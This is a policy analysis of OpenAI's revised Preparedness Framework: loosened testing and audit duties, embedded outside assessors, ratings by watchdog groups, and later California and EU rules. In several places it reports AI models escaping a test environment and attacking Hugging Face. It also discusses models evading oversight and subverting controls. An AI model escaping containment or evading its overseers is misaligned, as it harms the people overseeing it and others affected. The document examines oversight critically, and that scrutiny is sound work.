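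The promised revision should give better evidence of why OpenAI left the acceptable risk undefined in 2025. If the reason was that it didn't yet know how to measure safeguards, its experience with several High models and one Critical model should now allow it to define a limit. If it still declines to, the more likely explanation will be that it wants to keep its releases flexible.

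## Less fixed testing and fewer promised outside checks

OpenAI can apply its release bar, or halt work on a Critical model, only if it finds out in time what the model can do. In the Beta version, it committed to a testing schedule, demanding worst-case tests and outside audits of the results. In version 2, it left most of these to its own case-by-case judgment. Some of the old commitments had technical flaws, and OpenAI had apparently not been keeping at least one.

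The change log that OpenAI published with version 2 covers only some of the changes:

| Duty | Beta version | Version 2 | In the change log? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to test | Throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release; during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| What to test | Versions trained for a particular misuse | A version that rarely refuses, with extra training if outsiders will get the weights | Only as "more detail" on methods |
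| Outside audits of results | At intervals set by the advisory group | None; outside testing where warranted and available | No |
| Regular report | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | A report for each covered release, to the advisory group | The new reports, but not the end of the monthly one |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | Deprioritized | Yes |
| Staff access | Reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits | No |
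| Suspected violations | No provision | Staff can report them and OpenAI must investigate | No |
| Publishing results | No explicit duty | Required for major releases, with redactions | No |

### When OpenAI has to test

Under the Beta version, OpenAI was to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute usually means the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a technique that makes training twice as efficient counts as a doubling. A tenfold increase in effective compute is about 3.3 doublings, so OpenAI would have had to test about three times along the way. The schedule depended on progress during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release anything.

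Under version 2, testing mostly follows releases. The framework covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company
- AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them
- major changes to the terms of use of an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it
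- small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

During development, OpenAI has to test a checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in training) only if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This is somewhat circular, because a good forecast depends on recent test results. OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped in July 2026, which shows how such a forecast can fail.

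The exception for existing Safeguards Reports could also cover more models over time. Once OpenAI has a report on High biological capability, it could argue that later models at the same level need no new biology tests. But OpenAI's examples of deployments the framework covers include every frontier model it plans to release, so the exception probably matters more for updates than for new frontier models.

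Outside evaluators wanted OpenAI to strengthen its testing instead. Three months before the revision, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for earlier tests and better forecasts rather than more testing just before release, because companies develop and use powerful models internally first. After the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

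The Beta version's schedule might have revealed the dangerous ability sooner, but earlier testing would not have been enough by itself. The models escaped from a test environment, so they would also have to be contained during any earlier tests.

OpenAI had a reason to reconsider the doubling rule. Reasoning methods can improve a model without much additional training, so a model might become much more capable without a doubling of compute. But the Beta version also required tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough" or any non-trivial change in ability, which should have covered reasoning models. OpenAI could have dropped the compute trigger and kept the other two.

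### Which version of the model to test

The Beta version promised tests of models that had no protections in place and had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) for a particular misuse. Version 2 instead calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools.

Removing a model's refusals reveals abilities it already has, while fine-tuning can also add new ones. In an invented example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions about laboratory problems correctly and refuses many of the others. A version that never refuses might get 60 right, and further training on laboratory work might raise that to 75. The Beta version called for testing the model after this further training. Under Version 2, testing the version that never refuses is generally enough, unless outsiders will be able to do the further training themselves.

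OpenAI reasons that a test should approximate what a real attacker could get from the model. Someone who only has access to ChatGPT can't retrain the model behind it, so testing a fine-tuned version would exaggerate the danger. This argument is weaker if the model is stolen, because a thief could fine-tune it. Version 2 requires the High standard of security only for models rated High. If OpenAI rates a model below High because it didn't test a fine-tuned version, it may also protect that model less well against the people who would steal and fine-tune it.

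OpenAI did test fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before releasing its weights. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, made 17 recommendations, which also went to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI would consider only test improvements that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could make within 14 business days with data it could obtain. The experiments did not cover self-improvement.

Under a footnote in Version 2, a model derived from one that OpenAI has already found to be below High also ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. OpenAI might derive a model by distilling the original (training a smaller model to imitate it), quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run) or fine-tuning it.

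The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper copy, which will usually be weaker than the original. It makes less sense for fine-tuning, which companies often do to make a model better at something. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of version 2 that it could now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". If so, a derived model can be much more capable than its parent, and OpenAI may need to test it to find out.

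### Steven Adler's complaint

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that version 2 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Goldman and Kahn reported. He also said that he was happy overall to see the framework updated and that OpenAI had not strictly been required to update it.

The change log supports the word "quietly". In its sixth item, OpenAI describes the new testing methods as added detail and says it will consider "a range of techniques", but does not mention dropping a promise to fine-tune. A reader who relied on the log would probably conclude that the tests had become more thorough. Adler's summary was slightly too broad, because version 2 still lists fine-tuning as a suitable test for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

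The log also leaves out two changes that reflect well on OpenAI, the new duty to publish results and the new procedure for staff to report violations, so OpenAI did not trim it to look good. OpenAI describes it only as a list of "key changes", so poor editing could plausibly explain some of the gaps. But the fine-tuning promise was unusual enough in the industry that OpenAI should have mentioned dropping it.

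In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler called OpenAI's commitment "truly laudable" and wrote that no other company had made it, but he found limited evidence that OpenAI was following through. One commenter, who had worked on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled telling colleagues then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning.

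Shortly before the revision, a Financial Times investigation also found that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models.

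OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Adler directly. The closest it came was telling the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's summary, that no standard required steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. No industry standard required fine-tuning, but OpenAI's own Beta framework did. The revision seems to have brought OpenAI's policy into line with what it was already doing.

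### How an indicative threshold works

OpenAI can't directly measure whether a model would enable a catastrophe, so its automated tests measure proxies, such as the share of hacking puzzles a model solves. Each test has a preset warning score, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold.

OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags. There is usually a trade-off between them. If ten of 100 models were truly High, two possible thresholds might give these invented results:

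| Threshold | Models flagged | Truly High among them | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher score | 12 | 9 | 75% | 90% |
| Lower score | 25 | 10 | 40% | 100% |

The lower threshold produces 15 false alarms instead of three, but doesn't miss a dangerous model. Under version 2, a miss is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to more work, perhaps a deep dive to check the automated result, but if no test reaches its threshold, the advisory group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further.

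OpenAI should therefore set the thresholds fairly low and sometimes order a deep dive for a model that passed the automated tests, since that is the only way to discover what those tests miss. Version 2 mentions "periodic" deep dives but gives no interval. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the thresholds, so outsiders can't always tell how close a model came to crossing them.

The system can work as intended, as it did when test scores led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

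### Faster progress or faster releases

OpenAI's technical reason for using automated tests is that reasoning methods let it improve its models more often. If releases are only weeks apart, OpenAI can't run a months-long laboratory study before each one. Automated test results are also easier to compare across models, and OpenAI can rerun the tests at little expense whenever someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

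Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, since OpenAI chooses to make the frequent releases that better methods allow. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the revision, linked the rival-release clause to growing pressure on AI companies to deploy models quickly. That pressure would also make automated tests attractive. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and that testers had days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4.

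The shorter schedule also affected outside testers. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes an outside assessment of o3 and o4-mini by testers who had spent "only three weeks" on it and thought more thorough testing would probably reveal more.

Less testing per release can be just as safe if each new model is only slightly better than the last, because OpenAI can reasonably build on earlier results. The Beta version's doubling rule would have helped to show whether models were improving in such small steps, because it tied the number of tests to the amount of progress. Under version 2, OpenAI could make the same progress in fewer, larger steps and be required to run fewer rounds of tests.

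The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested checkpoints instead of final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. Testing checkpoints can catch a danger early, but it can't replace testing the finished model if training continues afterwards.

### Audits, reports and drills

In the Beta version, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and protections, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. But the Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place, and in both of its worked examples OpenAI added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Because the Beta version set no date for the first audit, OpenAI could have gone the full sixteen months until version 2 without one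 and still complied.

Version 2 has three looser provisions for outside checks. If OpenAI decides a release warrants deeper testing, it will have third parties evaluate the model "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders stress-test its safeguards if it thinks this is warranted and good testers are available. The advisory group may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

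An evaluator tests the model and reports what it can do, while an auditor checks whether OpenAI ran its own tests properly and reported them accurately. Audits matter because those tests largely determine the model's rating. Version 2 keeps regular third-party audits only for security controls, such as those against theft of a High model.

OpenAI also cut back on routine reporting. The Preparedness team previously had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, with updated risk scores, forecasts and any new kinds of danger. The leadership, the board or the advisory group's chair could change the interval. Version 2 doesn't require regular reports, so the team needn't write one in a month without a covered release.

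Under the Beta version, the board was to receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". Version 2 omits that phrase and gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports. The committee can still find out whatever it wants, but it will probably learn less than before if it doesn't ask.

Employees could previously see the reports and decisions, with redactions. They can now request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. The revision also gave them a formal way to report suspected violations, which OpenAI promised to investigate. This is an improvement, but employees who see only a summary are less likely to notice a violation.

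OpenAI explained only one of these cuts, the end of the yearly drills. It said it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously attacking its own safeguards to see whether they hold. Those attacks test the safeguards, while the drills were meant to prepare people for a fast-moving emergency and to test how the company would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI later set a 30-minute limit for judging serious alerts, and people get better at such quick decisions by practicing.

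### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Constantin, senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological and cyber risks, and the company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

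The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had published Constantin's article without first asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, but if Jain coordinates the leaders closely, the practical difference may be small. OpenAI listed leaders for the three Tracked Categories but didn't mention anyone responsible for the Research Categories or for dangers that fit no category, which the old team had been expected to look for.

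Version 2 had made such a reorganization easier. The Beta version assigned much of the work to the Preparedness team, including the tests, the forecasts and the monthly report. Version 2 doesn't mention the team and assigns its duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the head of the safety organization. OpenAI could therefore break up the team without violating its framework, whether or not it did so in July.

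### The embedded assessors of November 2026

Outside groups kept testing OpenAI's models after April 2025, though OpenAI had no fixed duty to arrange this. For example, Apollo Research, Irregular and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all tested GPT-5.3-Codex, but they mainly studied the model rather than how OpenAI worked.

That began to change after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for such work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors published them.

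On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
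| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly also its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
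| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

The assessors can get access to source code, training data, unreleased checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This lets them examine much more than a finished model, including the stage of development when the July incident happened.

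The main dispute is about access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

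Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers can at least know where the gaps are. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

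OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the Trump administration, without mentioning the pledge.

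The assessors' independence varies. Goodfire's arrangement looked to Mowshowitz much like contract work. But he relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests the company values its independence. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies. OpenAI's rules for the program include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

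The program doesn't restore the audits that OpenAI promised in 2023. Transluce comes closest, because it will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. But none of the four assessors' stated tasks includes checking the biology or cybersecurity results that determine whether a model is rated High.

### Why the duties became looser

Competition best explains why OpenAI stopped promising to test fine-tuned versions of its models. The tests were slow and expensive, no competitor had promised them, and OpenAI was apparently skipping them while it shortened its testing. A change of mind about the tests' value could explain a narrower requirement, since most attackers can't retrain OpenAI's models. But if OpenAI had dropped the tests for that reason, it would probably have said so in the change log, as it did with the drills.

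A change in OpenAI's thinking is a more plausible explanation for the automated tests and the end of the doubling rule. Reasoning models had weakened the link between computing power and ability, and automated tests suit frequent updates. Such a change explains less well why OpenAI tied most testing to releases, since METR had just published an argument for testing earlier.

Neither explanation accounts well for the changes to monthly reports, board documents and staff access. These duties hardly delayed releases, and OpenAI identified no fault in them. Staff turnover seems a more likely cause. The team that had to write the monthly report had lost two leaders in less than a year, and by April 2025 OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups. A reporting duty can easily lapse in those conditions without anyone deciding it was a bad idea.

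There is little sign that government retreat contributed to these changes. Biden's order required developers to report certain test results but set no testing schedule and didn't require independent audits, so revoking it removed neither duty. In Europe, pressure was increasing because the AI Act was about to require formal evaluations of the most powerful models.

The return of outside scrutiny in late 2026 only partly helps distinguish between the explanations. Within a few months, OpenAI's models had attacked another company, its main rival, Anthropic, had promised embedded evaluators, and the White House had obtained new commitments. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, which fits the rivalry explanation best. But OpenAI has so far met it through temporary agreements, and version 2 of the framework still doesn't require an outside audit of its capability ratings.

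## How outsiders judged version 2 and what later laws required

OpenAI announced version 2 as an update with "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the changes had split safety and security experts. Two months before the update, in a report for the Paris summit on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had said it could deploy only models rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Version 2 explained much better how OpenAI would choose and test safeguards, but dropped that limit. Whether the framework became stronger therefore depends partly on whether it is judged by how well it describes OpenAI's procedures or by how much it restricts what OpenAI may do.

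### Does version 2 guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) gave the harshest assessment in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, a theory of what objects let people do. In their example, a football makes a game possible only if someone finds it, can play, and lives among others who want to play too. They applied the theory to the framework by asking what it lets three actors do: the chief executive (or a designee), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

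Each provision they examined got one of six labels. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest, because nobody can work around a provision of that kind. A "request" asks for something that the actor can still avoid doing. A provision can also "encourage" or "discourage" an action, or simply "allow" it. These are some of their classifications:

| Provision of version 2 | Actor | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
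| The leadership appoints the advisory group | Chief executive | Request: sole control over who evaluates risks |
| The leadership may decide without the group | Chief executive | Allow: bypassing risk evaluations |
| The same provision | Advisory group | Refuse: blocking a decision by the leadership |
| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee | Request: stepping in when necessary |
| OpenAI drops the Low and Medium levels | Chief executive | Encourage: releasing Medium models without extra safeguards |

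Coggins and colleagues found no demands in version 2. Only one provision received either of their two strongest labels, and it stops the safety advisers from blocking the leadership.

One paper compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 1,600 risks in 24 categories. Version 2 calls for systematic evaluation of some risks in three of those categories. The paper concluded that the framework asks for evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers release such models.

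The count of categories is the least persuasive part of Coggins and colleagues' analysis, because the catalog includes toxic content, unequal performance across groups and environmental harm, which a framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths isn't meant to cover. They acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and many other problems outside the framework. Their finding about Medium models is also weaker than it sounds, since the Beta version allowed OpenAI to release those models too.

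The finding that the framework lacks certain demands matters more, but the study's method makes that finding almost inevitable. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file. By this standard, any company policy that the chief executive can override would guarantee nothing. The Beta version would have failed too, including its rule against releasing models above Medium, because the leadership also had the final say then. The method is good at identifying who makes the final decision, but it can't show whether the revision weakened the framework. The study covered only version 2 and did not systematically examine its legal setting, which changed a few months later.

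One of their supporting claims needs better evidence. They wrote in September 2025 that Altman co-led the board committee that oversees his decisions, but cited OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which doesn't show who led it a year later.

### A better structure with weak commitments

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman said he preferred the new structure but thought the text still committed OpenAI to very little.

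His main complaint was that "sufficiently minimize" would be a correct standard for a danger of any size, so it doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be. He found the High threshold in biology similarly vague, because OpenAI doesn't say whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them to reach it.

Stein-Perlman also found a gap in how OpenAI uses test results. OpenAI calls them a lower bound on a model's ability, but it needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is below High. He suggested adding a safety buffer. For example, if a score of 70% indicated High and testers thought better methods could add ten points, OpenAI would treat any model above 60% as High. Version 2 doesn't mention a buffer, although OpenAI has since treated some models as High because it could not rule that level out, which has a similar effect.

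He called version 2 "weaker but more honest" on outside checks, because OpenAI had ignored the Beta version's promise of independent audits. If he is right, dropping the promise removed little protection in practice. But it also left outsiders without a commitment they could criticize OpenAI for breaking.

Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants" in any case, a conclusion close to that of Coggins and colleagues. He based it on the company's record, which he considered very poor, rather than on the framework's wording.

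### OpenAI's grades before and after

Two organizations have rated OpenAI against its competitors since before the revision. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, asks a panel of experts to grade companies from F to A+. Its *AI Safety Index* (2024), published four months before version 2, gave OpenAI's safety framework a D-. The summer *AI Safety Index* (2025), published three months after version 2, raised the grade to C. The winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) raised it again, and the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), left it unchanged.

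| Edition | Safety framework | Overall grade | Overall score | Overall rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | D- | D+ | 1.32 | 3rd of 6 |
| July 2025 | C | C | 2.10 | 2nd of 7 |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2nd of 8 |
| July 2026 | C+ | C | 2.28 | 2nd of 9 |

The overall grade fell in 2026 because the score slipped by 0.03, just past the boundary between C+ and C.

Version 2 probably accounts for some, but not all, of the rise in the first half of 2025. Framework grades went up for five of the six companies that appear in both editions. OpenAI's rose by 1.3 points on the numerical scale, more than those of its two closest competitors, Anthropic (0.7) and Google DeepMind (0.6), but not more than those of Meta or xAI, which had both started with an F.

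The panel's comments in July 2026 were less favorable than its grade. The reviewers criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group and for making some requirements depend on what competitors do. They also found no clear link between the thresholds in version 2 and particular tests or scores. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it disclosed that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The panel reviewed evidence up to 3 June, so it didn't consider Astra or the attack on Hugging Face.

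Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose staff had criticized OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a panel might grade every company harshly, but that would not explain why OpenAI's framework grade rose.

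The other organization, SaferAI, rated OpenAI's risk management "weak" in October 2024, according to Time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI scored 33% in SaferAI's later assessment. The two ratings can't show whether the framework improved, because SaferAI changed its method. In 2025 it considered only the framework, whereas in 2024 it had considered everything a company had published, including system cards and research.

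The later rating is still useful for comparing companies. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI came second, one point behind Anthropic and well above the median of 18%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 51%, so OpenAI could have made much firmer commitments just by copying its peers.

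On individual criteria, OpenAI's results varied widely:

| Criterion | OpenAI's score |
| --- | --- |
| A committee that advises on risk | 90% |
| Oversight by the board | 90% |
| Clear procedure for release decisions | 75% |
| Someone who can challenge management | 50% |
| External audit | 50% |
| Encouraging staff to speak up | 25% |
| Sharing information with governments and peers | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% |

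Stelling and colleagues gave the Safety Advisory Group a score of 90%, while Coggins and colleagues treated it as nearly powerless. These judgments are compatible because Stelling and colleagues mainly checked whether a framework describes a process, while Coggins and colleagues asked whether anyone could get around the group. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with a process that works badly.

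Both rating organizations reward detail, and version 2 describes safeguards and decisions in more detail than the Beta version did. They are less suited to detecting the loss of a simple rule such as the Medium ceiling. But one loss did show up in the scores for finding previously unknown risks. None of the twelve companies scored above 10%, and Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI's Beta version had included a workstream for this.

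The evidence suggests that version 2 gives better guidance on managing a dangerous model than the previous version did, but restrains OpenAI less. Before the revision, OpenAI had apparently not carried out the promised audits, but it had observed the Medium ceiling.

### What California and the European Union require

When OpenAI wrote version 2, nobody could fine the company for breaking it. California changed that with SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for recognizing capabilities that could cause a catastrophe and how it applies protections in response.

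The fine can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is a small deterrent for a company that spends billions on computing, and an official finding that OpenAI had broken its safety policy would probably harm it more.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The code of practice, finished a month earlier, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For example, it must apply suitable protections throughout a model's life and state which kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's duties in August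 2026.

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and protections, then requires it to do what it wrote. This partly answers the objection that a framework is only a PDF file, because a firm promise in a framework the law covers now has legal force. But a vague promise still doesn't bind the developer to much. If a developer writes that it "may" consult outside experts, it complies whether or not it consults them.

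Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, OpenAI faced few consequences for breaking an ambitious commitment, but now it could be fined. The Beta version's promise of independent audits would have been awkward to keep in a document that California could enforce, although OpenAI can't have dropped it for that reason unless it foresaw such a law in April 2025.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

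OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under SB 53, on 28 May 2026. For the EU, it is the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which may contain commitments that outsiders can't see. OpenAI kept version 2 as its own policy and did not revise it at the same time.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
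| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in scope | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Models in scope | Releases with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions, which depend on computing power |
| Upper levels in biology and cybersecurity | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words |
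| Safeguards for each level | Set out for High | Adapted to each model, with no list for each tier |
| Development at the top level | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No equivalent duty |
| Outside experts | Testing where OpenAI finds it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

OpenAI did not lower its danger thresholds to match the lower harm bar, so the change may be smaller than it looks. In biology, Tier 2 begins at the same point as High, so a model could perhaps contribute to 60 deaths without reaching either. The lower bar may still affect OpenAI's decisions, because the company has to judge whether the remaining risk of such an incident is acceptable before it releases a model.

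### Which promises became binding

The legal document now includes a version of version 2's central release rule. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further protections "sufficiently minimize" it. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Recording those conditions gives OpenAI a written reason to reopen a decision if one of them arises.

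The legal document also commits OpenAI to publishing its reasons for any material change within 30 days, along with a log of the changes. This would have helped readers of version 2, since the April 2025 log was much less complete. But the commitment covers only changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, so OpenAI could revise the Preparedness Framework again without explaining itself as fully.

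Other promises appear to remain voluntary. The legal document does not require a halt at Critical, list the protections a High model needs, or set conditions for loosening safeguards after a rival's unsafe release. It covers internal use only where a model might get around the people or systems overseeing it. SB 53 therefore probably gave less legal force to the August 2026 halt on Astra than it would have if version 2 had still been OpenAI's only published framework.

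The boundary between the documents isn't entirely clear. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the legal document cites an appendix of version 2 for more detail on who makes decisions. California could argue that this citation makes the appendix binding on OpenAI. In its February complaint, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. Anyone making a similar complaint today would first have to show that the broken promise was in the legal document or that the legal document had incorporated it.

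OpenAI's stated reason for the separation is sensible. Its own policy can use definitions that no law has adopted, change as the science does, and go beyond what the law requires. A company might also be more ambitious in a document it can't be fined for violating. The danger is that the most demanding commitments will stay in the document that nobody can enforce. Anthropic had already made the same choice in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main policy.

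### What returned with regulation

OpenAI restored some of the subjects that version 2 had removed or downgraded. Harmful manipulation is a heading again but has no levels. Loss of control has three tiers, and the highest describes a model that evades oversight and can gather resources "against active countermeasures". That is close to the ability to survive and replicate that the Beta version rated Critical. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It also added a lowest tier in three areas, which gives weaker models a rating again, much as Low and Medium did.

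Nuclear and radiological weapons returned under a heading they share with chemical and biological ones, but the upper two tiers describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI repeats that it needs more research on nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI did not restore the Medium ceiling, the tests of fine-tuned models, the yearly drills or the regular audits. In place of tests at every doubling of effective compute, it says it may run lighter tests "from time to time", for instance when it updates a model.

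Subjects that OpenAI had dropped came back once laws required a framework, but this does little to favor the government retreat explanation over the others. OpenAI would have had to comply with those laws whatever its reasons were in 2025. A company that had dropped persuasion because its tests were bad, or because its rivals didn't track it, would also have added a section on manipulation when European rules called for one.

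OpenAI's choices where the law gave it discretion are better evidence. It could have moved the restored subjects into the Preparedness Framework, brought back the old levels for manipulation, or promised audits again. It did none of these, which suggests that it had its own reasons for leaving them out.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI promised this kind of check in 2023 and withdrew the promise in 2025, but it may soon have to accept one by law.
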